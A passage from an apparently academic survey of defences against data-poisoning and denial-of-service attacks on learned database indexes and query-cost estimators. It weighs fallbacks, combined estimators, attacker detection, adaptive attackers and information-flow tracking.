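A memory cap would stop an attacker from crashing the whole server through ALEX, provided it applied to the entire index. ALEX's existing limit applies to each pointer array separately.

A cap on one resource can move the damage to another, depending on what the index does when it reaches the cap. If it refuses new keys, an attacker can fill it and block the other shops' orders. If it expands nodes instead of splitting them, an attacker can make it extremely slow, as the tests of the modified ALEX showed.

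A better response is to fall back to a method that does not depend on the pattern of the keys. An overloaded ALEX node could become a small B-tree, which splits its keys evenly whatever their values, with any duplicates kept in a separate list. Only lookups in that part of the index would lose the speed of the learned design. But an attacker could force many nodes to switch, so the index might eventually become an ordinary B-tree with some extra code.

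An optimizer can fall back to a conventional plan while a query is running. Suppose the conventional plan should take 12 milliseconds, and a poisoned model picks one that takes 400. The database stops the bad plan after 12 milliseconds and starts the conventional one, so the query takes about 24 milliseconds instead of 400. This at most doubles the conventional plan's time if that time is known in advance. If the database relies on a poor forecast instead, it may stop good plans too early. Running both plans at once removes the need for a forecast, but takes up to twice the work.

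Fallbacks help with slowdowns but not with leaks. Switching from one method to another can abruptly change response time, which gives a timing attacker a signal that is easier to detect.

Some indexes repair themselves without a fallback. Jue found that poisoning ALEX beforehand has limited lasting effect once the index adapts to its workload. But the ability to adapt also makes ALEX vulnerable while it is running.

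### Combining several estimators

The other countermeasure from Li and colleagues combines all six estimators they attacked. A small neural network weights each forecast, and the database uses the weighted sum. After the attack, the combination was the best or nearly the best on both the film database and STATS. But it did not clearly outperform all the individual estimators, and Li and colleagues say that a real improvement in the worst case needs further study.

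Combining forecasts works best when different models make different mistakes. Here, all six models had learned from the same altered data. If none of them has learned about the new campaign in the earlier example, every forecast for it will be close to zero, and so will any weighted average. The database also has to train and store the six models and a seventh that weights their forecasts, and run all seven for each forecast.

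Fresh information, such as the current samples that RobustMSCN receives, may help more than adding models, but gathering it takes some time before every query.

The database could also decide when to retrain by counting how many joined rows each change affects, so that adding the missing campaign would count as 100,000 changes instead of one. It would have to calculate that number for each insertion, and an attacker could make it retrain constantly by inserting rows that affect many joined rows.

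### Finding the attacker

An index usually receives a key and the location of a row, but not the name of the user who sent them. The database tracks which account is connected, but it does not normally pass that information to the code that splits nodes and fits lines. An administrator may see memory use jump without knowing whose keys caused it.

Storing an account number with every key would fix this but use a lot of memory. At four bytes each, the account numbers for 200 million keys would take up 800 MB, while the PGM-index for the YCSB dataset takes up 1.2 MB even after an attack. A counter for each account would take much less space. It could record how many splits and expansions the account's insertions trigger, but some might be counted against the wrong account. If the attacker fills a node almost to its limit and stops, the victim's next order triggers the expansion and is counted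 against the victim.

Attackers can also slow down or spread the work across accounts. Crashing ALEX with duplicates takes about 500 insertions, which is 17 a day for a month, or ten from each of 50 accounts. Enlarging a PGM-index takes 20 million insertions, which is 20,000 per account even with a thousand accounts. Detection by volume therefore works better against the PGM-index attack, which does little damage, than against the ALEX attack, which crashes the server.

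Moving slowly is more of a problem for an attacker using PACE, because each update would contain only a few poison queries among many ordinary ones, and ordinary training repairs much of the damage between updates.

PACE can also evade detection by imitating past queries, with little loss of effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

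That measure compares the poison queries with the workload as a whole. A defender could also compare each account with its own history. A small shop would look odd if its mix of queries suddenly matched that of the whole workload, even if each query were normal. PACE's preparations may be easier to spot than the poison, because the attacker has to run EXPLAIN and count rows for many queries that an ordinary shop has no reason to send.

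False alarms limit any such detector. Suppose a database receives 100,000 ordinary queries a day, and the detector catches 90 percent of poison queries but flags 1 percent of the ordinary ones. If the attacker sends all 450 poison queries in one day, about 29 percent of the alarms are correct. If the attacker spreads them over a month, the share falls to a little over 1 percent, and the administrator would have to look through about 1,000 alarms a day to find 13 or 14 poison queries.

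### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker may read about a defence and plan around it, so testing the defence only against the original attack can make it look stronger than it is. The clearest case is the change to ALEX that prevented memory crashes. It stopped the attack it was meant for but failed against one that the researchers designed to exploit the change.

The results for the noise and the combined estimator come from Li and colleagues' original attack, which was not adapted to either defence. This probably matters little for the combined estimator, because the attack relies only on forecasts following the training data, which is still true of six models together. It matters more for the noise, because an attacker can plan around a correction that always goes upwards.

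Almashaqbeh and colleagues designed learned Bloom filters whose security proofs rely on secret keys. This is a stronger basis than relying on the attacker not knowing the design.

Secret keys are harder to use in a learned index. Scrambling the order numbers with a secret function would stop the attacker from choosing where an entry lands. But it would also destroy the sorted sequence that the index uses to find every order between 100 and 200, and the regular pattern that makes the order numbers easy to fit.

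### Tracking whose data affects whom

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its owner and carries the labels through every calculation. If the software adds a number from one shop to a number from another, the sum gets both shops' labels. Before sending a result to a user, the software checks whether that user may receive data with those labels.

Labelling data by the shop that supplied it works well for ordinary queries, where the attacker's 450 orders have only the attacker's label. But the line in a shared learned index depends on every shop's keys, so the line has every shop's label, and so do its predictions and the response times that depend on them. A strict rule would then block every answer, while a rule that exempted the model would miss the leak. The labels also don't measure the strength of an influence, so a shop that supplied one key out of 200 million gets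 the same label as one that supplied half of them.

Tracking is more practical while developers are designing the system. They can trace through the code once to find which components mix data from different accounts, then decide which to separate. Finding these components is close to answering the first question in Schuster and colleagues' framework. This work takes developers' time but does not slow queries, whereas tracking labels in a running database takes memory and processing time for every value.

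Limited tracking can help after an attack. If the training log records which account sent each query, the administrator can remove a suspect's examples and retrain the estimator. For 10,000 examples, the account numbers take about 40 kilobytes. Cleaning up an index is harder because the harmful keys belong to real rows. Someone has to decide whether to delete those rows, some of which may be genuine orders.
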